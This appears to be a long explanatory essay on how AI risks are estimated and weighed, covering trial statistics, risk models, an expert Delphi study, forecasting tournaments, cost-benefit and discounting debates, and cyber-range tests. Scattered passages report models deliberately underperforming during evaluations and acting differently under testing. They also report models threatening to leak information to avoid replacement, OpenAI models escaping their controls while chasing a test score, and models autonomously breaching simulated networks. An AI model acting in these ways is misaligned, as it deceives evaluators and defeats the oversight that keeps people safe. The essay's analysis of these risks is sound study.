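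Harms that could occur in any single use of a system are much easier to study, because testers can run many trials. If 1,000 independent trials produce no harm, the same formula, with 1,000 in place of 4, rules out probabilities above about 0.3 percent per trial. At that rate, a million conversations would still produce about 3,000 harms. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Asking a model the same question a thousand times does not give a thousand independent trials, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass every trial and still cause harm in real use.

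The assumption that the probability stays constant is also doubtful. AI systems in 2026 can do far more than those in 2022, so the early years are mainly evidence about weaker systems.

### Tests and risk models

Capability evaluations let assessors look for danger before any harm occurs. Their main limitation is that a capability is a source of risk and not a measure of it, as Jackson and colleagues emphasise. A model that can find flaws in software does damage only if someone directs it, or it directs itself, at a target with weak enough defences. The World Internet Conference describes tests in which models carried out multi-step attacks on practice networks without active defenders. Such tests show that a model can carry out these attacks, but not how often criminals will use that ability or how much they will steal.

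Tests can also miss a danger altogether. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in real use. In one study they cite, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely changed. In other experiments, models deliberately did worse when researchers were evaluating them. Testers also cannot try every input, and some models that refused a harmful request would answer it when a user put it in the past tense.

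Assessors use risk modelling to try to connect a capability to the harm it might cause. The approach comes largely from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a severe reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined those probabilities. AI assessors do much the same when they describe the steps from a capability to a harm and then quantify each one.

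Suppose that 200 criminal groups each attempt a cyberattack once a year, and that the attack has three steps, with chances of success of 50, 20 and 10 percent. All three steps succeed in 1 percent of attempts, or two a year. If each successful attack causes $50 million in damage, the expected annual damage is $100 million. If AI raises the chance of success at each step by half, to 75, 30 and 15 percent, about 3.4 percent of attempts succeed and the expected damage rises to nearly $340 million. A moderate improvement at each step more than triples the harm, which would not be obvious from three separate test scores. This kind of model can also help defenders find the step where extra protection would reduce the harm most.

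The results are only as accurate as the numbers for each step, and Jackson and colleagues explain why those are hard to get. A new kind of attack has little history, so the numbers often come from experts who estimate what a given test score would mean in practice. Most current models also assume that the steps are independent, which is rarely justified. Two safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will fail together 1 percent of the time if they are independent, but 10 percent of the time if the same trick defeats both. A modeller could try to estimate these dependencies, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and ten quantities already form 45 pairs.

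Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because its parts and purpose are fixed, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. Any risk model of such a system will therefore leave out some scenarios. Those scenarios add nothing to the estimated total, so a low total may only mean that the modellers missed something. Risk modelling is still worth doing, partly because modellers have to state assumptions that others can dispute.

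### What 272 experts expected

Since both tests and risk models depend on judgement, some researchers ask experts for their judgement directly. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a well-known expert. They then see how the others answered and why, and may revise their answers.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely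 they thought each level was over the next five years.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

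The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
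| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals describe uncertainty about the experts' average answer, not the range in which the true risk probably lies. The categories also overlap. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could be counted in either of the first two rows.

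Adding the figures together would therefore be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. But if the same few events would set off most of the catastrophes the experts considered, the overall chance could be little more than 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this overall probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

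Mitigation lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, fell by 8 percentage points to 9 percent. But every risk still had at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five stayed above 10 percent: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). People usually call the last two short-term problems, so the experts did not assign high probabilities of catastrophe only to futuristic dangers.

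These reductions are weak evidence that any particular policy would work, because the study did not specify the measures and experts may have imagined quite different ones. The largest estimates could also fall by the most.

### Why forecasters gave lower numbers

In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate the probabilities of future events, explain their reasoning and try to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure in the Delphi study is about 60 times the highest of these estimates and more than 2,000 times the lowest.

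Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. The tournament forecasters estimated the chance of an event that kills about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. An event that killed a million people would count in the Delphi study but be 800 times too small for the tournament. In the Delphi study, $100 billion in damage would also count, even without any deaths, and that is less than a tenth of one percent of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. An expert could expect cybercrime to grow past the higher threshold without imagining anything unprecedented.

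Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at about 0.4 percent. Both groups answered the same question, so the definition cannot explain the difference. People who study a danger may overestimate it, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. But nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a year or two.

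Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with a forecasting platform's answers to a question about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. They found that the two agreed loosely, to within a factor of ten. The tournament results were much further from theirs, which suggests that differing definitions of disaster account for much of that gap.

The study acknowledges faults in its severity scale. The scale treats very different outcomes as equal, and the study suggests that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The financial threshold seems too low by comparison. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would correspond to $13 trillion, or 130 times the study's threshold. The scale also has a gap, because a loss of $50 billion is too large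 for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Small changes in the wording could move a risk across the 10 percent line.

The study is therefore useful evidence of which risks specialists take seriously, but much weaker evidence that the world faces a one-in-five chance of the kind of disaster most readers would picture when they read "catastrophe".

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Governments have to make decisions with evidence of this quality, a predicament that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, but their effects on society take much longer to discover, and major laws usually take years. Officials may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a danger that could have been reduced.

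Rules made early can become outdated as the technology changes. Some governments decide which models need special precautions by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. These thresholds were reasonable when officials chose them, but they may now miss some of the models that officials were worried about.

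The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but it arises partly because developers keep much of what they know to themselves, including what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how a model did in internal tests. A government can require them to disclose more without waiting for scientific advances. Other gaps in knowledge are harder to close. Nobody can yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular answer, or guarantee that it will never behave in a certain way.

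Some precautions need less evidence than others. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models without having shown that the models were dangerous, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A developer can relax a safeguard later if it proves unnecessary, so adding one by mistake would do fairly little harm.

### Will the answers come in time?

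Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that waiting will not resolve the dilemma for the largest risk. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent. The figure is rough and meant to draw attention to basic disagreements about AI that Irving expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Irving therefore wants a pause in AI development now.

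Answers may come late partly because researchers can only study the systems they have. Reed, summarising an interview with Irving, notes that all the evidence for companies' alignment plans, meaning their methods of making AI do what people want, comes from models that are still worse than humans in important respects. Methods that work on those models may fail on a more capable one, and by then the failure might be impossible to correct. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving thinks that to kill everyone, an AI system would need to be skilled at hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination among agents. Irving considers these skills very close to what companies deliberately train models to do.

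The argument about timing is stronger than the 50 percent estimate, because open questions do not by themselves imply a 50 percent risk. Giving even odds to each of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for a severe loss of control (ability, tendency and opportunity) and treating them as independent yields 12.5 percent, while assuming many separate routes to disaster could yield more than 50 percent. But if the decisive evidence can come only from systems that are already too powerful to control, it will come too late whatever the risk is.

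El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence. The traditional argument that AI could cause human extinction begins with Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion and ends with a superintelligent machine whose goals conflict with ours. El Louadi argued in November 2025 that researchers had observed none of the things this requires: sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that resists correction. El Louadi concluded that their absence after sixty years "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about an existential catastrophe in the near term.

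The reasoning is valid up to a point. Suppose someone gives equal odds to an annual catastrophe risk of 10 percent and one of 1 percent. Four years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, if the risk is high, and 0.99⁴, or 96 percent, if it is low. Those four years raise the probability that the risk is low from 50 percent to only 59 percent. If the danger begins only when machines surpass people at AI research, we should expect no catastrophe before then whether the later risk is high or low, so the earlier years should not shift the odds at all. Most of El Louadi's sixty years would be among those earlier years. Similarly, the absence of nuclear war before 1945 is not evidence that nuclear weapons are safe, because the weapons did not yet exist.

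One of the things El Louadi looked for was a lethal misalignment that nobody could correct. That would be the catastrophe itself, so it could never have served as a warning, and its absence shows only that the catastrophe has not happened yet. The other premises can be compared with events.

The claim about self-improvement has held up best, though it has weakened. Nobody has shown an AI system improving itself over many generations without human direction. But in 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that El Louadi mentions, found a way to cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by about 1 percent. Reed reports that Irving now finds a rapid transition to superintelligence plausible because models can do so much of the work in AI research and software engineering, although Irving allows that it could take 10 to 20 years.

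El Louadi also argued that progress was slowing. Annual R&D spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on a well-known multiple-choice test had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the test's maximum score is 100 and leading models were already near 90, so their gains had to shrink however capable they became. Over the same years, the length of the tasks AI agents could complete kept doubling.

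The claim that models lack strategic awareness was already doubtful when El Louadi made it. In June 2025 Anthropic had published tests, set in fictional companies, in which models from several developers threatened to disclose sensitive information to avoid being replaced. Researchers had staged those situations, which is a fair reason to doubt the results, but the controls and the victim were real when OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026. Those models planned and carried out a harmful course of action that nobody had asked for, which El Louadi had treated as speculative. They seem to have been trying to get a better score on a test, so the escape does not prove that they had lasting aims of their own.

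A Bayesian has to update on such events as well as on their absence. In the example above, four years without such an event favoured the low risk by a factor of about one and a half. An escape twice as probable under the high risk as under the low one would outweigh that evidence. By El Louadi's own rule, scepticism is therefore less justified at the end of 2026 than it was a year earlier.

The escape also partly answers Irving, because it shows that some disagreements can be settled in time. People had long disagreed about whether AI models would break out of the limits set for them. They learned that some would, and they learned it while the damage was still small and the developer could still regain control. But no one can yet test whether today's alignment methods will work on systems more capable than people, because no such system exists.

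## How should a frequent harm be weighed against an unlikely catastrophe?

Governments and companies have to decide, before experts agree, how much to spend on harms that happen every day, such as fraud with cloned voices, and how much on a catastrophe that may never happen. The answer depends on both probabilities and values, and people often argue about one when they disagree about the other.

### The risk matrix

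Many organisations begin with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Managers place each risk in a cell and deal first with those that are high on both. In a tentative matrix for AI, Sætra and Danaher placed runaway AI that causes human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They also rated environmental damage from data centres as very likely, but with a medium or low impact compared with activities such as construction. They add that proper analysis could change any of these placements.

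Their advice to consider all risks together and give each a proportionate effort comes from two principles of risk management, alignment and proportionality. (Alignment here does not refer to the goals of AI systems.) They also warn against both overlooking a real danger and imagining one that doesn't exist. Someone who exaggerates a risk may spend too much on preventing it and may give up useful applications of AI.

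A matrix helps start a discussion, because people who disagree can point to the cell they would change, but it is a poor way to set a budget because its cells are very coarse. If "very high impact" begins at $1 billion, a $1 billion loss and the end of humanity are in the same row. If "low likelihood" means anything below 1 percent, one chance in 200 and one in a million are in the same column.

A matrix can even put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company calls a likelihood high if it is above 50 percent, and an impact high if it is above $50 million. A billing error has a 70 percent chance of costing $5 million, and a data leak has a 40 percent chance of costing $35 million. The billing error is rated medium because its likelihood is high, and the leak is rated low because neither its likelihood nor its impact is high. But the billing error's expected loss is $3.5 million and the leak's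 is $14 million, so the company would deal with the smaller risk first. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the risk analyst Tony Cox's work on matrices, notes that when impact rises as likelihood falls, ranking risks at random can be better than using the matrix. AI risks seem to fit that pattern fairly well, since many of the frequent harms are small and the largest ones are rare.

The more basic problem is that a matrix ranks risks without showing how much spending would reduce each one. A large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a small one with a cheap remedy.

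### Comparing measures

Economists usually compare measures by their expected value. A measure against a possible catastrophe is worth its cost if

(reduction in probability) × (loss) > cost.

For a harm that happens many times, the number of incidents prevented takes the place of the reduction in probability.

Suppose an agency has $500 million, enough for one of two ten-year programmes. The first would reduce fraud in a country where 100,000 scams a year cost victims $2,000 each, or $200 million in total. It would prevent 30 percent of the scams, saving $60 million a year, or $600 million over ten years. The second would lower the probability of a $1 trillion disaster during those ten years from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, which is worth 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. Both programmes are worth more than they cost, but the second has the greater expected benefit for the same money.

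If the estimate of the catastrophe's probability were ten times too high, the programme would still remove a tenth of the risk, but this would lower it only from 0.1 to 0.09 percent.

| Programme (each costs $500 million) | Value if the estimate is right | Value if the estimate is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $600 million | $600 million |
| Catastrophe | $1 billion | $100 million |

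The ranking reverses, and the catastrophe programme is no longer worth its cost. The two programmes are equally good if the initial probability is 0.6 percent. AI experts' and superforecasters' answers to the same question about human extinction differed by a factor of more than seven, so the agency's choice could depend on whom it asked.

This makes better estimates worth paying for. If the agency thinks 1 percent and 0.1 percent are equally likely to be right, the catastrophe programme is worth $550 million on average, slightly less than the fraud programme's $600 million. If a study could first reveal the right figure, the agency would choose the catastrophe programme at 1 percent, gaining $1 billion of value, and the fraud programme at 0.1 percent, gaining $600 million. The average would be $800 million, which is $200 million more than the fraud programme alone. The agency should therefore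 be willing to pay up to $200 million for the study, though no existing method could give it such a clear answer.

The agency could also check the fraud programme much more easily, since scams should fall from 100,000 a year to about 70,000. It would learn almost nothing about the other programme from ten years without a catastrophe, because the chance of that outcome was 99 percent without the programme and 99.1 percent with it. This makes it easier for officials to fund something useless without anyone noticing, though it does not reduce the programme's expected value.

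AI developers rarely publish the probabilities and sizes of loss needed to weigh a frequent harm against an unlikely catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts safety-critical industries, which judge whether a risk is acceptable by combining the severity of a harm with its likelihood, with developers of the most advanced AI, which mostly use capability thresholds instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of zero for quantifying how much risk it would tolerate, because the framework referred only to "severe harm" without defining it. Without a probability or a size of loss, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer's precautions are proportionate.

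### "Big bang, low bar"

Expected value gives weight to small chances of enormous losses, but in public debate people often dismiss small chances altogether. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) wanted a slogan to remind them that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday.

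Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail. Their managers agreed at first and recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, and the managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management said it had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

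Human extinction would kill more than a billion times as many people as the *Challenger* explosion, so Price suggests a stricter standard, that of commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

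It is unclear what should count as a flight for AI. If developers released 1,000 models a year and each had a one-in-10-million chance of ending humanity, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 percent a century. A developer also could not show from experience that its models met the standard, since that would take about 30 million releases without a catastrophe.

Price's point about the burden of proof is more convincing. Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea that people should consider what will happen if they are wrong. Emergency rooms investigate many possible heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Similarly, wrongly dismissing a danger of extinction would be far worse than wrongly investigating one, so someone who wants to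 set the danger aside needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants to look into it. Price applies this even to critics who are AI experts.

One objection is that the principle could justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks a passer-by for their wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However unlikely the passer-by thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Similarly, anyone who wanted to stop a new technology could describe a terrible enough disaster and point out that its probability is not zero.

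Price thinks this worry is reasonable in general, and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. A mugger has no expertise, whereas several leading AI researchers are concerned about extinction. But Price does not think the objection applies to AI at present, because the probabilities these researchers give are far from tiny.

That reply is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it is a less complete reason to pay for a particular measure, which may have only a tiny chance of preventing even a fairly likely disaster. A small donation to AI safety research, for example, is unlikely to make the difference because it is a small part of a large effort, much like one vote in an election. Contributing to such an effort is a better reason to pay than a mugger's promise, though the donor still needs some evidence that the whole effort works.

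### When caution does harm

Some people would prefer a precautionary rule to calculations with such uncertain numbers. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A strict version would forbid an activity until its supporters had proved it safe. Another rule, called "maximin", is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is.

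The mild rule is hard to reject, but it still requires estimates, because nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of its benefits. The strict rules are hard to apply when caution can also do harm. If delaying AI might cause deaths, nobody can prove that delay is safe either, and a rule applied consistently would forbid both delay and progress. Maximin gives no guidance if the worst outcome is the same on both sides. For example, humanity might go extinct because of AI or in a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop.

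Equipment intended for protection can also add to the danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses asteroid deflection. A system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and leading advocates of reducing existential risk have concluded that developing one would be a bad idea.

The economist Jones (2025) calculated how much risk people might accept for the benefits of AI, assuming that it would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but had a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of consumption added the same amount to people's well-being, they should accept a 33 percent risk of death. Under the more cautious assumption that each doubling adds less than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to about 2 percent or lower, because people who already live comfortably would gain little from more possessions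 but could lose all their remaining years. But if AI also halved death rates, even fairly cautious people should accept a 25 percent risk, because they would be exchanging one risk of death for another.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

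The case for speed requires confidence in the medical benefits of superintelligence as well as a willingness to take risks. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a one-year delay would save more present lives than it lost only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would have this effect, a reduction of more than about 0.07 points would be enough.

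Averages can also lead to conclusions that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,000 years. Building it would raise the average from 40 years to 50 even if it had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's models reduce this problem by allowing each additional year to count for less. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also warns that the analysis leaves out important considerations, including the view that the main goal should be to minimise existential risk. The statistician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, still finds Bostrom's support for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

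### Disagreements about values

Two people could agree on every probability in these examples and still choose differently because, for example, they disagree about how much the future matters. Discounting means giving less weight to a cost or benefit the later it comes. The practical reason to discount is that money invested now can earn a return, so a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years. The other reason is pure time preference, a value judgement that well-being counts for less simply because it comes later.

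Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US government guidance on discounting has included annual rates from 2 to 7 percent. Preventing a $1 trillion loss a century from now is worth about $138 billion today at 2 percent, but $1.2 billion at 7 percent. If the loss is ten years away, the figures are $820 billion and $508 billion. The choice of rate therefore matters much more for a distant catastrophe than for one that could happen within a decade, as some people now think an AI catastrophe could.

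People also disagree about whether it matters that future generations exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought killing everyone would be many times worse, although the death toll is almost the same, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Someone who holds this view would still consider extinction terrible, because about eight billion people would die, but would not count the missing generations as a further loss.

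Many people think it matters more to help someone who is badly off. This could reverse the agency's choice between its two programmes. If most scam victims are poor and the agency counts each dollar they lose as two, the fraud programme is worth $1.2 billion, more than the catastrophe programme. However, poor people would probably suffer in the catastrophe too, so the agency would also have to give extra weight to those losses. Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for developing superintelligence sooner, presumably because people who are ill or close to death have less to lose by taking the risk and more to gain.

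In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to the whole method. They argue that experts' guesses about unprecedented events make calculations look more precise than they are, and that a benefit to some people cannot simply outweigh a violation of other people's basic rights. The point about rights is a strong reason not to let a public agency use discriminatory software on the grounds that fixing it would take money from catastrophe research. It helps less when an agency has to choose between two programmes that both protect people, since either choice leaves some people unprotected.

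### Does the case depend on future generations?

Müller and Spielkamp are especially critical of arguments that multiply a small probability of extinction by a vast number of future people, which gives an expected loss greater than any present harm. The best-known argument of this kind is in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

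Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1 percent over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. On their lowest estimate, 100 trillion people will live in the future, so each dollar would do as much good as saving one life. Bed nets against malaria save about one life for every $4,000 spent.

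Their argument fails under even a modest rate of pure time preference, but they think it is compatible with giving priority to the worse off. They also offer a partial answer to people who hold a person-affecting view. If AI took control without killing everyone, a large population might live under its rule for a very long time, and safety work could make those lives better.

The comparison changes if only people alive today count. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save, on average, 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at a cost of $12,500 each. Bed nets would save about three times as many lives for the same money. But American regulators consider it worth spending about a thousand times as much as $12,500 to prevent one death. On these figures, a rich country can justify paying for AI safety without longtermism, although a donor who wants to save lives as cheaply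 as possible would need longtermism to prefer AI safety to bed nets.

Shulman and Thornley make this second case in detail. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They consider a set of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and estimate that these would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because such an event would kill at least five-ninths of the population, the measures would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, a low official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

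The assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement that nobody can check. The measures would cost more than they were worth if the reduction was less than about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total cost, so the result applies more to the package as a whole than to spending on AI.

Shulman and Thornley also think that if longtermism treats the loss of future generations as overwhelming, a government might have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not tolerate. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve nearly as much, because it already supports the most effective measures and further spending has diminishing returns. One exception is underground refuges, which would save few people alive today but might allow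 humanity to recover. They suggest that governments fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for future people's sake. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) arrives at much larger sums, also without giving weight to future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

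In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Safety spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would achieve half of the possible reduction. The best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1 percent, which for the United States is around $300 billion a year, in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third.

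Jones's result depends on the probability, as the agency's choice does. In the main example, where the risk of extinction is 1 percent, the first dollar spent on safety buys roughly three dollars of benefit. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it buys only about 30 cents, and society should spend nothing. The effectiveness of the spending is an assumption too, and nobody knows whether there are enough good projects to absorb hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Jones gives a serious reason to think that more spending would be worthwhile, but not a reliable figure for how much.

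Thorstad questions the longtermist argument on different grounds. A high existential risk does not necessarily make reducing it more valuable, because a high risk in every century also means that humanity probably has a short future. If each century of human life has the same value *v* and the same probability of extinction *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is then worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

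Now suppose that people can remove a tenth of the risk, but only in this century. If the risk is 20 percent per century, they reduce it by 2 percentage points. Surviving the century is worth 5*v*, counting the century itself, so the reduction is worth 0.02 × 5*v*, or 0.1*v*. If the risk is 2 percent per century, they reduce it by 0.2 points and survival is worth 50*v*, so the reduction is again worth 0.1*v*. The results match because a higher risk allows a larger reduction but also means a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly. A tenth of the value of a century of human life is a great deal, but less than the astronomical value that longtermists often claim.

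Longtermists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.1 percent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity would probably not survive to the end of it. Thorstad doubts that wiser institutions or greater wealth will reduce the risk so far and so soon, but does not consider whether advanced AI could.

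That omission matters because many people who fear AI also expect that a well-controlled superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. If the risk otherwise stays at 20 percent, even a 10 percent chance that the danger will end after two centuries would make the reduction worth about 1.7 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests another answer, which is that the long-run risk may be much lower than critics assume. But this doesn't help someone who believes the risk will stay high.

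None of this weakens the argument based on people alive today. Cutting a 20 percent risk of extinction by a tenth would save about 160 million of them on average, ten times as many as cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth. For people who think extinction is likely, saving those alive today is therefore a firmer reason to act than the hope of a vast future.

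## How do judgments of AI risk change with capability and with values?

Many people have changed their minds about AI risk since 2023, and not only because they learned more about it. New evidence can show that a harm is more likely or more severe than people thought. But using AI every day or seeing it constantly in the news can also make a danger feel closer, even to people who have learned nothing new about its probability. People with different values can also reach different judgements from the same facts. Only new evidence gives everyone a reason to revise their estimates, so it matters which of these factors caused a change.

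### Cyberattacks: from forecast to test result

Until 2026, the idea that an AI model could break into a company's network by itself was a forecast. That year, a model did it in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from surveying a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

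The conditions made this easier than a real attack. The network was small and weakly defended, the institute had left a route through it, and nobody was watching for intruders. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The Decoder reports that a later version finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second range that the earlier version had failed.

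The AI Security Institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted route in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, at $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The two successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

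With so few runs, the exact success rates are somewhat uncertain. At 95 percent confidence, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Twelve successes in twelve attempts, on a network that was harder to attack, rule out any rate below about 74 percent.

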